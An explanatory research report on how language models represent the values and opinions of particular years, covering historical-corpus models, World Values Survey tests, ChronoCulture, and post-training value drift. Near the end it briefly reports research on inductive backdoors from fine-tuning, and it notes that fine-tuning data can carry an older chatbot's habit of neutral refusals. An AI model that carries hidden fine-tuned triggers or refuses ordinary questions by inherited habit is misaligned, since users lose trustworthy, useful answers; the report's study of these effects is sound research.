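Bounded models do worse on general tests. Talkie scores lower than its twin on average, and removing questions that nobody could have answered in 1930 closes only about half of the knowledge gap. On easy school science questions in *A Language Model from 1913*, TypewriterLM scored 43% and Talkie 56%, while the much smaller Qwen3-4B scored 77%.

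The same is true of models with recent cutoffs. ChronoGPT-Instruct versions won only 13% to 17% of comparisons with a similarly sized Qwen model, which was trained on about 31 times as much text. He and colleagues also had the models pick shares based on news headlines between 2007 and 2023. Picks by the ChronoGPT version from the year before each prediction had a Sharpe ratio (return relative to its variability) of 0.95, compared with 1.53 for the Qwen model and 1.76 for a larger Llama. ChronoGPT's lower score reflects both weaker ability and a lack of hindsight, and this comparison can't show how much each contributed. He and colleagues therefore treat its result as a minimum for what a model could have predicted without hindsight.

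For historical models, the shortage of text is a bigger obstacle than the cost of computing. A common rule of thumb is that a model needs about 20 tokens of training text per weight.

| Model | Training text | Tokens | Weights | Tokens per weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | English, before 1931 | 260 billion | 13 billion | 20 |
| TypewriterLM | English, 1700–1913 | 54 billion | 7.24 billion | 7 |
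| GPT-1914 | English, 1880–1914 | 26.5 billion | 774 million | 34 |
| Wieszcz-XIX (largest) | Polish, 1800–1918 | 6.7 billion | 349 million | 19 |
| Lüshi-1840 | Classical Chinese, before 1840 | 1.2 billion | 983 million | 1 |

(Tokens vary in length between models, and in the Chinese one each character is a token, so the last column is only a rough comparison.)

Historical training text is easier to collect in English than in Polish. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical English, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. The Polish developer had already gone through everything that the Internet Archive's search returned for the period. The national library has more text, but the developer could not access it at the time. Training all three Polish models cost about $104, so a larger computing budget would not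 have helped much. Training on the same text a second time helps, but only about half as much as moving to the next larger model.

Narrowing the period makes the shortage worse. A historian who wanted a Polish model of only the 1860s would have to discard most of those 6.7 billion tokens, and many languages have far less print than Polish.

The surviving text is also a biased sample. Nearly four fifths of the Polish text comes from one library in Kraków, and 94% of the scanned documents are issues of periodicals. Almost 98% of TypewriterLM's text comes from Harvard's book collections. The Chinese corpus is weighted towards official histories, commentaries on the classics and religious canons, and its developer had to leave out 825 books that could not be dated, which further reduced the share of poorly documented genres. A model trained on any of these would mostly reflect people who wrote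 for publication, whose views may have been quite different from their neighbours'.

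## Which year's values does a model give, and does naming a year change them?

Opinion surveys include people who never write for publication, and a few have asked the same questions in the same countries for decades. Researchers can therefore ask a language model how people in a country would answer and check which year's survey its answer most resembles. Two studies from 2026 did this and reported that models often describe attitudes from years before the latest survey. The models make large errors and miss much of the change between surveys. However, random errors alone would produce such a lag, and in the same data the models' answers lean toward recent surveys.

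In all of these tests, the model describes other people's views rather than judging or advising. In a typical one, it estimates what share of adults in Argentina in 2017 would choose each point on a scale from "never justifiable" to "always justifiable" for homosexuality. The results measure how accurately models describe past public opinion, which is only indirect evidence about the values behind their advice.

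### The survey and its map

Since 1981, the World Values Survey has asked people about religion, family, politics and trust in rounds called waves, usually interviewing at least a thousand people per country. Wave 4 ran from 1999 to 2004, wave 5 from 2005 to 2009, wave 6 from 2010 to 2014, and wave 7 from 2017 to 2022. According to the European Values Study's *new dataset versions*, a final update to wave 7 in April 2024 added a 2023 survey of India. The University of Michigan's *WVS World Values Survey* gives 2024 to 2026 as the planned dates for wave 8. For most countries, then, the newest survey available to researchers was from 2017 to 2020. If attitudes have kept moving in the same direction since, a model that describes the present correctly should give answers slightly further along that trend than the survey's.

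Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel developed a map that condenses some of the World Values Survey's questions into two axes. One axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values and mainly reflects the importance of religion. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which favour tolerance, participation and personal choice. The survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) reports that most countries move towards the secular and self-expressive corner as they become richer and better educated, while their positions relative to one another stay stable.

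Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, used this map to test Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen3.6-Plus. They chose 40 countries that had taken part in wave 7 and at least two of the three waves before it. A country's position comes from thirteen numbers, eight for the first axis and five for the second. Each number becomes a score:

score = (country average − average of all respondents) / standard deviation of all respondents

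The researchers reverse the sign where necessary, so that a higher score means more secular or more self-expressive. For example, the average rating for whether homosexuality is justifiable, on a scale from 1 to 10, is 3.58, with a standard deviation of 3.21, so a country with an average of 5.19 scores 0.50 on that question. The researchers then average the scores on each axis to get the position.

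To place a model's answers on the same map, they asked for a response distribution, meaning the share of a population that would choose each option. They used three versions of each question:

- one about "a population of adults", with no country or year
- one about adults living in a named country
- one about adults living in that country in the year of a particular survey

They asked each question ten times and averaged the answers.

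### Answers about a country with no year

When the prompt named only the country, all four models placed it fairly close to its position in the latest survey. The average distance was 0.15 units for Gemini, 0.18 for Claude, 0.19 for GPT and 0.24 for Qwen. For scale, the average country is 0.40 units from the centre of the map. When the prompt named no country, the models' answers were much farther from the latest surveys, at 0.49 to 0.62 units.

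The errors varied more between countries than between models. Iran had the smallest average error, at 0.09 units, and Thailand the largest, at 0.40. South Korea, Japan and Taiwan were also among the five worst. Daryani and colleagues point out that most of the places with the largest errors have plenty of online text in their own languages, so a shortage of data doesn't easily explain the pattern.

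They then looked for the survey that best matched each undated answer, meaning an answer to a prompt that names no year. That survey's year is the model's implicit anchor for the country. They left out four countries whose values had hardly changed. The table shows the results for the other 36, with a last row calculated for this report as a comparison.

| Model | Average lag in years | Average lag in waves | Countries where the latest survey matched best |
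|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 4.5 | 0.67 | 56% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 4.7 | 0.69 | 58% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.0 | 0.89 | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.0 | 0.97 | 36% |
| Random matching | about 8 | 1.19 | 30% |

### Could random errors explain the lag?

An implicit anchor can be the latest survey or an earlier one, but not a later one, because none exists. An error towards an older survey can therefore count as a lag, while an error in the opposite direction counts as zero. Even a model with perfectly current knowledge would have a positive average lag if its answers contained some random error. Daryani and colleagues report that all four lags are statistically distinguishable from zero, but this means little for a measure that cannot be negative.

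A better comparison is with a model whose answers contain no information about time at all. For a country with three surveys, such a model would match the latest survey, the one before it and the oldest equally often, so its average lag would be (0 + 1 + 2) / 3 = 1 wave. With four surveys, the average would be 1.5 waves. Of the 36 countries, 22 have three surveys and 14 have four, which gives

(22 × 1 + 14 × 1.5) / 36 = 1.19 waves

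All four models have a shorter lag than random matching would give. Gemini and Qwen are clearly better than random. GPT's 95% confidence interval runs from 0.61 to 1.19 waves, so it ends almost exactly at the random figure. Claude's runs from 0.69 to 1.25 and includes that figure. Random matching would give a lag of about eight years, based on the survey dates for 28 of the 36 countries, so Claude's lag of seven years doesn't show that its knowledge is seven years old. Its answers may be too imprecise to distinguish one survey from another.

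The models' errors are certainly large enough for that. At least eight of the 36 countries, including Japan, Brazil and the Netherlands, moved less than 0.15 units per decade, so two surveys six years apart would differ by less than 0.1 units. The models' average errors were 0.15 to 0.24 units. With errors that large, small differences can determine which survey is closest.

The average distances give a different picture from the anchors:

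| Model | Latest survey | One earlier | Two earlier | Three earlier (14 countries) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.155 | 0.186 | 0.226 | 0.256 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.180 | 0.184 | 0.227 | 0.295 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.194 | 0.222 | 0.257 | 0.266 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.230 | 0.270 | 0.316 | 0.335 |

On average, every model's answers are closest to the latest survey, and the distance grows with each earlier one. If the answers contained no information about time, the distances should be roughly equal. If the models were typically a full survey wave behind, the second column should have the lowest numbers. Only Claude comes close to that, with answers almost equally far from its two most recent surveys. Its answers could reflect a point between them, a few years before the latest survey.

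But this measure can be misleading too. Most countries moved towards self-expression over the period, so a model that exaggerates self-expression will tend to be closest to the latest survey, whatever information it has about dates. Claude, GPT and Qwen exaggerated it by 0.04, 0.09 and 0.12 units respectively. Gemini did not, yet it also matched the latest survey best, so this bias isn't the whole explanation.

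A single time lag also doesn't explain the models' errors on both axes. Claude, GPT and Gemini made countries look about 0.05 units too traditional, as an out-of-date model would. But on self-expression, Claude and GPT were ahead of the latest survey, and Qwen was ahead on both axes.

A fairer test would measure how far the model's answer falls along a line from a country's first surveyed position to its last. An answer could then fall past the end of the line as well as short of it, so random errors would largely cancel out. Daryani and colleagues have published the models' answers and the map positions, so other researchers could do this without running the models again. For now, the data support only the claim that the models' undated descriptions lean towards recent surveys, with errors often larger than the change between surveys. They don't establish a lag of four and a half to seven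 years. The lag in factual knowledge has firmer support, since researchers could trace old Wikipedia pages in the training data.

### How well models reproduce change

A model may describe a country's present values well but its past values poorly. Daryani and colleagues tested this by naming the year of each survey in turn and comparing the changes in a model's answers with the changes in the survey results.

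The answers usually moved in the right general direction. For 83% to 92% of the 36 countries, the angle between the two movements was less than 90 degrees. For half to two thirds of them, it was less than 45 degrees. But the answers didn't move far enough. In the ten countries with the clearest direction of change, such as Germany, Turkey and Brazil, the median share of the real distance that each model covered was:

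- 0.45 for Claude
- 0.56 for Gemini
- 0.58 for GPT
- 0.68 for Qwen

In the four countries that had hardly changed, all the models' answers moved too far. The median movement was 0.10 units in the surveys and ranged from 0.11 to 0.17 across the models. Four countries are too few to conclude much from, but both results would make sense if models applied some typical amount of change to every country.

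A model could predict the direction of change fairly well if its answers simply became more secular and tolerant over time for every society. To test for this, Daryani and colleagues checked whether each model's changes happened in the right periods. Suppose a country became more religious between 2000 and 2006 and then less religious by 2012. A model that has learned this history should match the surveys better with its two changes in the correct order than with the order swapped, while a model that only follows a steady trend should match them equally well either way.

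They measured agreement with the cosine of the angle between the two movements, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. They then subtracted the average agreement after shuffling the periods:

| Model | All 36 countries | The 14 countries with four surveys |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
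| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.00 | 0.03 |

Countries with four surveys provide a better test because they have three movements to shuffle instead of two. In that group, every model except Qwen did better with the periods in the right order. Only Gemini's result held in every version of the test, including one that left out nine countries with missing questions. Qwen covered the most distance, but its answers showed no sign of matching when the change happened, so covering more of the distance is not enough to establish that a model's answers reflect a country's history.

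In six countries (India, Indonesia, Japan, Jordan, South Korea and Zimbabwe), values moved one way and then turned back. The researchers confirmed these reversals with a separate index built from other survey questions. Four models and six countries gave 24 chances to reproduce a reversal. In seven of these, the model turned by at least 120 degrees at the right survey. The model also covered at least half the real distance in only four of the seven: Claude and GPT for Japan, GPT for Indonesia, and Gemini for Jordan. Claude turned at the right time for Zimbabwe but covered only 19% of the distance.

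Even the seven sharp turns may not reflect knowledge of the reversals. If every movement pointed in a random direction, a third of the 24 turns, or eight, would be that sharp. The true chance figure is probably lower because the models' movements mostly go the same way. To find it, researchers would need to count how often the models make sharp turns for countries that did not reverse, which the study doesn't report.

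### Measuring change one question at a time

An average over thirteen numbers can hide changes that cancel out. *ChronoCulture* compares the full distribution of responses to each question. It combines the World Values Survey with the International Social Survey Programme, which repeats each of its topics roughly once a decade. The benchmark has 408 questions and covers 72 countries between 1985 and 2022. Each of its 10,360 pairs consists of one question asked in the same country in an older and a newer year.

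The distance between two distributions depends on how many people would have to change their answers and how far along the scale they would have to move. For K evenly spaced options, it is

W = (1 / (K − 1)) × Σ |difference in cumulative share|

The sum covers every option except the last, and the cumulative share for an option is the proportion of people who chose it or an earlier one. W is 0 for identical distributions and 1 when everyone moves from one end of the scale to the other.

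In one pair, people in Bangladesh say whether army rule is a good way to govern the country. The table shows the survey results in percentages, followed by two invented predictions.

| | Very good | Fairly good | Fairly bad | Very bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey, 1996 | 1.0 | 5.8 | 23.1 | 70.1 |
| Survey, 2018 | 13.1 | 25.9 | 22.2 | 38.9 |
| Invented prediction for 1996 | 8 | 20 | 30 | 42 |
| Invented prediction for 2018 | 12 | 25 | 28 | 35 |

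The cumulative shares for 1996 are 1.0%, 6.8% and 29.9%, and those for 2018 are 13.1%, 39.0% and 61.2%. They differ by 12.1, 32.2 and 31.3 percentage points. The mean difference is 25.2 points, so W is 0.252. "Very bad" was the most common answer in both years, so a test based only on the most common answer would have missed this change.

The invented predictions are 0.067 apart. Dividing this by the real change between the two surveys, 0.252, gives a magnitude ratio of 0.26, so the predictions changed about a quarter as much as the survey results did. Both predictions are closer to the 2018 results than to the 1996 results. The prediction for 1996 is 0.188 from the 1996 results and 0.064 from the 2018 results.

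*ChronoCulture* tested six models: Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen models. It first asked every question without a year. For each model, it then kept the three quarters of the pairs where this undated answer came closest to at least one survey, to focus on questions the model knew something about.

The next table groups the pairs by the size of the real change. The counts are from before this selection, and the other columns give the range across the six models. The last two columns leave out pairs where the two predictions were identical.

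| Real change (W) | Pairs | Identical predictions for both years | Median magnitude ratio | Median agreement in direction (cosine) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate, 0.03 to 0.10 | 5,535 | 16–56% | 0.60–0.95 | 0.21–0.50 |
| Strong, 0.10 to 0.20 | 1,828 | 12–46% | 0.38–0.50 | 0.71–0.88 |
| Very strong, 0.20 or more | 390 | 10–33% | 0.26–0.40 | 0.84–0.92 |

The remaining 2,607 pairs changed by no more than 0.03, about what sampling error could produce. The models still predicted a change larger than 0.03 for 30% to 36% of these pairs.

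When attitudes changed a lot, the models usually got the direction right but captured well under half of the change. The ratio of the model's change to the real change falls partly because of arithmetic, since the pairs are grouped by the real change, which is also the denominator. A model that always moved its answer by 0.05 would have a ratio of 0.83 for a real change of 0.06 and 0.20 for a real change of 0.25.

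Some underestimation is also reasonable. Someone who is unsure how much opinion changed should give a cautious estimate, which will be too low for the largest changes. A well-informed person would probably underestimate them too, but neither study tested people for comparison. Identical predictions are harder to justify, especially when opinion moved by 0.20 or more.

### When both predictions match the same year

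In 80% to 87% of pairs with at least a moderate change, both of a model's predictions were closer to the same year's survey, as in the invented example. In only 9% to 15% was each prediction closer to its own year's survey. Even a model that follows the change perfectly can produce this pattern, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the models hardly distinguish the two years.

Suppose support for some policy rose from 40% to 45%, and a model predicts 50% for the older year and 55% for the newer one. The predicted rise of 5 points is correct, but both predictions are closer to the newer survey because the model overestimates support in both years. Most of the pairs in this analysis changed by less than 0.10, and errors of about that size were common, so this effect must explain part of the result.

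The very strong changes are a better test because the two surveys' results are much further apart. Even there, both predictions were closer to the same year's results in 67% to 79% of pairs. The models' answers for different years are therefore too similar, though the overall figure overstates the problem.

The models did not consistently favour the older year. Both predictions matched the older survey in 38% to 42% of the pairs and the newer survey in 41% to 45%. If the models' information about public opinion were mainly out of date, both predictions should have matched the older survey more often than the newer one.

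Performance also depended on the topic. Among pairs with strong or very strong changes, the models' predictions moved in the right direction 94% of the time on family questions in the International Social Survey Programme, but only 45% to 52% of the time on democracy, social inequality and work, about what guessing would achieve. On democracy and political engagement, the models estimated stable opinions better than they tracked large changes. They predicted both years to within 0.10 for 71% of stable pairs but only 17% of pairs with large changes.

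This fits the idea that models rely on a general assumption that societies become more liberal over time. That assumption works well for attitudes to family life, which have often moved that way, but it helps little with support for army rule or trust in government, which can rise or fall with events in one country. *ChronoCulture* didn't test this explanation directly.

Accuracy also fell more sharply outside the West. In the World Values Survey, the models were about equally accurate on stable attitudes in Western countries, the Middle East and North Africa, and sub-Saharan Africa (71% to 73%). On attitudes that had changed a lot, accuracy was 35% for Western countries, 19% for sub-Saharan Africa, and 16% for the Middle East and North Africa. The gap was smaller in the other survey.

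### Does naming the year help?

In the map study, naming the year of the latest survey barely affected the models' accuracy, changing each model's average distance to that survey by less than 0.01 units. Daryani and colleagues note that a large change was unlikely, because "adults living in Brazil" and "adults living in Brazil in 2018" refer to nearly the same period. Adding a recent year therefore won't correct the models' existing errors, although naming earlier years did change their answers.

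*ChronoCulture* tests both older and newer years. For each pair, the researchers calculated

benefit = (distance from the undated answer to that year's survey) − (distance from the dated answer to that year's survey)

A positive number means that naming the year brought the answer closer to the survey. Across the six models, answers moved closer for 20% to 44% of questions and farther away for a similar share. Between 11% and 54% of the dated answers were identical to the undated ones. On average, naming a year made almost no difference or slightly increased the error.

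The way the researchers selected questions probably explains some of that increase. They kept the questions where the undated answer happened to match a survey well, which gives undated answers an advantage. The study's checks on Llama support this. Naming the older year increased the average error by 0.0001 with every question included, 0.0078 with the usual selection, and 0.0131 with only the best-matching half. Naming the newer year still increased the error by 0.0030 with every question included, so the selection doesn't explain the whole increase.

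Naming the older year did help when opinion had changed by 0.20 or more. It reduced the error by 0.03 to 0.05 on average, and in most models it helped two to three times as often as it hurt. That is a modest gain for changes this large, and fewer than 4% of all the pairs changed that much. Naming the newer year made almost no difference even for these pairs. If undated answers mostly reflected old attitudes, naming the newer year should have helped most, so this result doesn't support the idea of a lag. However, the models may also be unable to use the newer year.

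For attitudes that changed little, using the same undated answer for both years would often be more accurate than using the dated predictions. Undated answers were within 0.10 of both surveys for 64% to 88% of stable pairs, while dated predictions were that accurate for 54% to 80%. For attitudes that changed strongly, dated predictions were that accurate for 23% to 37% of pairs, compared with 16% to 25% for undated answers. Naming a year therefore helps somewhat if attitudes to the subject have changed a great deal, but may make the answer slightly worse if they haven't.

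These tests may underestimate what a model can do with a date. *ChronoCulture* limited each answer to 120 tokens and allowed no explanation. In the tests of prompted cutoffs, models trained to reason did much better at working out what people in an earlier year would have expected. A model allowed to reason before answering might recall when a country legalised divorce or held its first free election and adjust its estimate, though it might also exaggerate the difference between the periods.

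Giving a model example answers from the target year might work better than naming the year alone. When Zhao and colleagues gave Llama 2 five questions with their 2022 answers, its other answers moved to 2022 even without a date in the prompt. Examples can also help a model match a country's opinions. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, tested eight models on wave 7 of the World Values Survey. They measured agreement as 1 minus the average distance W, so 1 is a perfect match. For China, the average agreement was 0.812 when the prompt named no country and 0.836 when it told the model to answer as someone from China. It rose to 0.860 when the prompt also included five response distributions from Chinese surveys. Examples helped in most of the ten countries tested, though not in Germany. Neither of the 2026 studies tried giving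 a model a few survey results from the target year.

### Do models favour the latest survey?

For each question and country, *ChronoCulture* also identified the survey year closest to the undated answer. The newest available year was closest in 46% to 48% of cases. Because more than half of the answers matched an older survey, the paper concludes that undated answers often reflect earlier attitudes. But most countries have more than one older survey, so more than half would match an older survey by chance as well.

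The study compares Llama's results with random choice. On questions with only two surveys, Llama's answer was closer to the newer one 54.6% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. On questions with three or more, it was closest to the newest 36.3% of the time, compared with 30.9% by chance. Across both groups, Llama's rate was 46% and the chance level was about 41%. The same chance level should apply to the other models, because the researchers kept equal shares of questions with each number of surveys. All six models therefore matched the newest year more often than chance, by about five to seven percentage points.

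Random choice is an imperfect baseline because a model that greatly overestimates support for something will give an answer closest to whichever survey found the most support, which is often the oldest or the newest. But this should make the oldest survey the closest match about as often as the newest, and Llama's answers were still closest to the newest more often. The preference is small, but with nearly 8,000 questions per model, it is unlikely to be only luck.

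Liu and colleagues reached the seemingly opposite conclusion that models agree most with present-day opinion. They compared models' answers to 75 questions with waves 5, 6 and 7, and found the closest agreement with wave 7. They suggest two explanations but tested neither: people working today provided the feedback for post-training, and social media has made recent opinions easier to collect.

The study's design weakens its evidence that the models' answers fit recent surveys better than older ones. The prompt asked for a distribution based on the model's understanding of "how humans may respond", without naming a country or year, so the researchers compared one general answer with every country and wave. They then looked at only five to eight countries for each model, chosen by how well the model's answers fitted wave 7. This favours wave 7 over the earlier waves, because a country was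 more likely to be chosen if its wave 7 results happened to be close to the model's answer.

The choice of countries may matter for another reason. Australia, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and New Zealand appear on most of the lists. If a model's general answer is fairly liberal, the answers from countries like these would move closer to it as the countries became more liberal. The model could then match wave 7 best even if its training had given it no information about when their attitudes changed.

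The three studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Liu and colleagues averaged over questions and countries and found the best match with the latest survey, as did Daryani and colleagues when they averaged over countries. The apparent lag comes from matching each country or question to its closest survey separately, which gives errors much more influence. Even then, the models matched the latest survey more often than they would by chance, though only slightly for some models.

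None of these results rules out a lag of two or three years, because the surveys are too far apart to detect one. A model that is ahead of wave 7 also currently looks the same as one that matches it exactly. Wave 8 should make the question easier to settle by letting researchers test whether a model's undated answer falls before or after wave 7.

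## What would putting a date on a model's moral defaults involve?

If a developer said that a model's values were those of 2024, the claim would be about the model's own judgements and advice. Opinion surveys can show how well the model describes what people thought in 2024, but there is much less research on its own judgements and advice, and none of it has yet produced a reliable date for them.

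### Describing, judging and assuming

A user could raise the subject of smacking children in three ways:

- "What share of Americans approved of smacking in 1986?" asks the model to describe a population, and a survey can show whether the answer is right.
- "Is it wrong to smack a child?" asks for a direct judgement.
- "My four-year-old won't stay in bed. What should I do?" doesn't mention smacking. The advice may suggest it, warn against it or leave it out, and so reveal an assumption that nobody asked about.

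A model's answers to the three may reflect different periods. For example, it could condemn smacking children when asked but give old-fashioned advice about bedtime. The table shows which methods researchers have tried on each.

| Method | Descriptions of a population | Direct judgements | Unasked assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a year in the prompt | Little effect, except where opinion changed a lot | No test known | No test known |
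| Fine-tuning | Tested on US opinion by year, with the language model itself unchanged | Tested by century, not by year | One test, of period behaviour in general |
| Steering activations | No test known | One sample answer per era | No test known |
| Training only on old text | No test known | Tested on twelve selected questions | Tested on what a model writes about ethnic and religious groups |

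### Fine-tuning on the morals of a period

No published study seems to have fine-tuned a model on one year's answers to some moral questions and then checked whether its answers to others moved to the same year, the way Zhao and colleagues did with facts. Three studies come fairly close.

Kim and Lee (2023), in *AI-Augmented Surveys*, used the General Social Survey, which has recorded Americans' views since 1972, to estimate opinion on questions in years when those questions weren't asked. A language model converts the text of a question into 50 numbers, and training produces another 50 for each respondent and 50 for each survey year. A small network combines all three to estimate the probability that the respondent agrees. The system did well at filling in missing years, including the rise in support for same-sex marriage, but only modestly on questions the survey had never asked. The language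 model never receives the year as input and its weights stay fixed, so the method doesn't change the model's own answers.

*Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models* (2023) fine-tuned GPT-2 on moral ratings of subjects such as divorce and cheating on taxes, taken from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center. The aim was to capture how moral views differ between cultures rather than between years.

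The closest work to putting a date on a model's moral defaults is *ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). They continued pretraining Llama 3 separately on text from each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first, producing nine versions in each of two sizes. They then used about 3,000 examples to teach the models to follow instructions, all of which GPT-4 had judged free of moral opinions and references to any period. Finally, they asked the models thousands of questions about moral dilemmas, values and worldviews.

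On worldview questions, such as how to interpret a discovery about the origin of the universe, versions from distant centuries generally agreed with each other less than versions from neighbouring centuries did. On basic moral questions, all nine versions gave similar answers. Qiu and colleagues suggest that some parts of morality have been stable throughout history, but they acknowledge that the models have "limited ability" to reflect historical trends in values. The answers would also be similar if most of Llama 3's modern values had survived the extra training. Even versions that reflected those trends well would be too coarse to date a model's values precisely, since one covers everything from 1901 to 2000.

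### Moral judgements from a 1930 model

A model trained from scratch on old text has no modern pretraining to overcome. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) compared Talkie, the model trained on English from before 1931, with GPT-5.5. Each model completed sentences with a verdict and a reason, including one about a married woman who takes a paid job when her husband can already support the household. The study sampled each model 25 times per sentence and picked one answer to represent it, giving priority to the side it took most often. The two models took opposite sides on ten of the twelve subjects.

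The way the researchers chose the subjects makes this less surprising. They started with about 420 survey wordings, many from old Gallup polls, and a separate list from the General Social Survey. For that list, they ranked the questions by how much opinion had changed and kept the one that had changed most in each category. They then removed questions that asked about facts, that Talkie could not have understood, or that did not produce a verdict from it. Of the 41 that remained, they selected twelve:

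- married women's paid work and women in high political office
- contraception, abortion, sex before marriage and same-sex relations
- interracial marriage and the employment of an openly gay teacher
- capital punishment, euthanasia, smacking, and police permits for buying guns

Yakura and colleagues describe these as contested positions, not a neutral sample of moral subjects. The result shows that training on old text can produce very different moral judgements, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

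The researchers also restricted GPT-5.5 to a favourable or unfavourable verdict, because 94 of its 300 initial answers took no position. Those 94 answers matter for dating the model's defaults, since an answer without a verdict cannot be compared with any year's opinion.

Talkie's disagreement with GPT-5.5 also doesn't show that its views date from 1930. For the eight subjects taken from Gallup, the researchers compared Talkie's verdict with the majority view in the oldest poll they had, and five matched. Random choices would match at least five of the eight 36% of the time. Abortion is a doubtful comparison, because the 1962 poll asked about specific circumstances. Without it, Talkie matched five of seven, and random choices would match at least that many 23% of the time.

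The polls also all come from after Talkie's cutoff. Gallup's begin in 1935, and the question about sex before marriage dates from 1969, almost forty years after Talkie's text ends. Yakura and colleagues write that no survey from the 1930s covers these subjects, although they quote Gallup questions from 1936 on married women's work and on birth control. If Talkie's answers don't match the polls, Talkie may misrepresent its period, or opinion may have changed before anyone measured it.

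The paper also sets out what researchers should report before they attribute a model's answers to a period. They should give the corpus's size, contents and end date, and state what it can and cannot represent. They should also compare the model's views with evidence from the time, and state how long after the cutoff that evidence was produced. To check the boundary, they should examine the whole system that people use, including prompts, search tools and safety filters, because modern information can enter through any of them. They should then test the assembled system for leaks, because a model's own account of what it knows is not proof.

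By that standard, the paper also has a gap. In one place it describes the Talkie that participants used as instruction-tuned, and in another it states that the historical model has no instruction tuning. This matters because Talkie's instruction tuning used ratings and conversations from Claude, which could have influenced Talkie's moral judgements. Yakura and colleagues suggest comparing Talkie with its web-trained twin, which would be more informative than the comparison with GPT-5.5, because GPT-5.5 differs from Talkie in size and training method as well as in the age of its text.

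Their main experiment shows why a wrong date would matter. A short encounter with a few contested opinions lowered people's view of a whole generation. In sessions that typically lasted 22 minutes, 240 people each predicted one model's verdicts on four of the subjects and talked with it. Before and after, they rated from 1 to 7 how much people a century ago valued being kind, honest, nice and good. The average rating fell from 5.49 to 4.66 among those who used Talkie, and from 5.54 to 5.39 among those who used GPT-5.5.

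Participants also noticed that Talkie endorsed equality in general but contradicted it when judging particular groups. A test with only general questions would miss this contradiction.

### Prejudice that nobody asked for

*Wieszcz-XIX* describes Polish models that provide some evidence about what a model assumes without being asked. Their developer first prompted the two larger models with a period phrase meaning "The Jewish question in Galicia", a region then under Austrian rule. Both continued with antisemitic newspaper prose. The smaller of the two produced a stock character of the time, a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The larger wrote in the style of a population study and invented figures that contradicted each other within three lines. Because the prompt named the subject, this test shows only that the models can reproduce the prejudice of their sources.

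The developer then prompted the largest model with openings that named no group. Of 2,577 continuations, 320 (12.4%) mentioned a national, ethnic or religious group. The developer read 32 of these and judged three prejudiced. If the rest were similar, about 1% of all continuations would be prejudiced, but three cases are far too few for a reliable estimate. The screen also gives no comparable rate for real newspapers, so it is unclear whether the model is more or less prejudiced than its sources.

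Scoring more of the continuations automatically did not solve the problem. Five modern language models applied the same written criterion to 301 mentions, and the highest resulting rate of prejudice was 6.3 times the lowest. Standard tests for bias would not help much either, since they use present-day stereotypes in present-day language. The developer recommends against offering its models to the public without a filter and a clear explanation of what they are.

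### The date of the instruction examples

An ordinary chatbot's values may depend less on its pretraining text than on its post-training. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion weights through this stage. At regular intervals, they asked the models 550 open questions on eleven subjects (for example, whether a country should stop immigration) and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

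Supervised fine-tuning changed the answers quickly, and the direction depended on the examples. The researchers compared two common datasets, WildChat and Alpaca, neither of which was meant to teach values. On immigration, fine-tuning the smallest Llama on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, and the model was close to its peak after 9% of the training. Fine-tuning it on Alpaca hardly changed neutrality but raised support by 0.15. This difference reflects the datasets, since 72% of the relevant examples in WildChat were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive.

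The next stage, preference training, shows a model pairs of answers and trains it towards the better one. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that it rarely changes the values set by fine-tuning, because the two answers in common datasets usually differ in style rather than values. This conclusion is a little too strong, since in their own results on climate change, two of the three training methods raised support by 0.20 and 0.27, more than Alpaca did for immigration. When the researchers wrote new pairs with one supportive and one opposed answer, a method called DPO shifted the model's views considerably, while another, PPO, left its views on immigration almost unchanged.

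If a model's values come mostly from its instruction examples, the date of those examples matters as well as the training cutoff. WildChat's answers came from GPT-3.5, and Bhatia and colleagues think WildChat's neutrality arises because GPT-3.5 often gave neutral refusals. A developer who uses those examples today may be passing on the caution of a much older chatbot. Similarly, the years in fine-tuning examples determine which year a model states, and fine-tuning on an old set of factual questions moved Llama 2's answers towards 2017.

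The effect of the date on values, though, is still an inference. Bhatia and colleagues did not vary the age of the examples or study pretraining. Researchers could test the effect directly by fine-tuning one copy of a base model on advice columns from 1995 and another on columns from 2025, with all dates removed, then asking both for advice on the same problems.

Fine-tuning examples might change a model's moral defaults even if they don't concern morals. *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley et al., 2025) reports that models fine-tuned to give archaic names for birds then spoke as if they were in the nineteenth century on subjects unrelated to birds. A developer who checked examples only for moral content would miss an influence like this. But a model that speaks this way may not give nineteenth-century moral advice, so a test would have to measure the two separately.

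### Which date should a model's values have?

Even a precise measurement of a model's values would not settle which values it should have. A developer could take at least four positions on that question.

One option is to follow the latest surveyed opinion. Surveys are public and include people who never write online, and following them limits a company's power to spread its own views. But a chatbot serves many countries, and a 55% to 45% split doesn't give a single default. A majority can also be wrong about how to treat a minority. A developer could have the model explain how opinion is divided. This is often useful, but it replaces the model's judgement with a description, and someone who asks what to do about a child who won't go to bed still needs advice.

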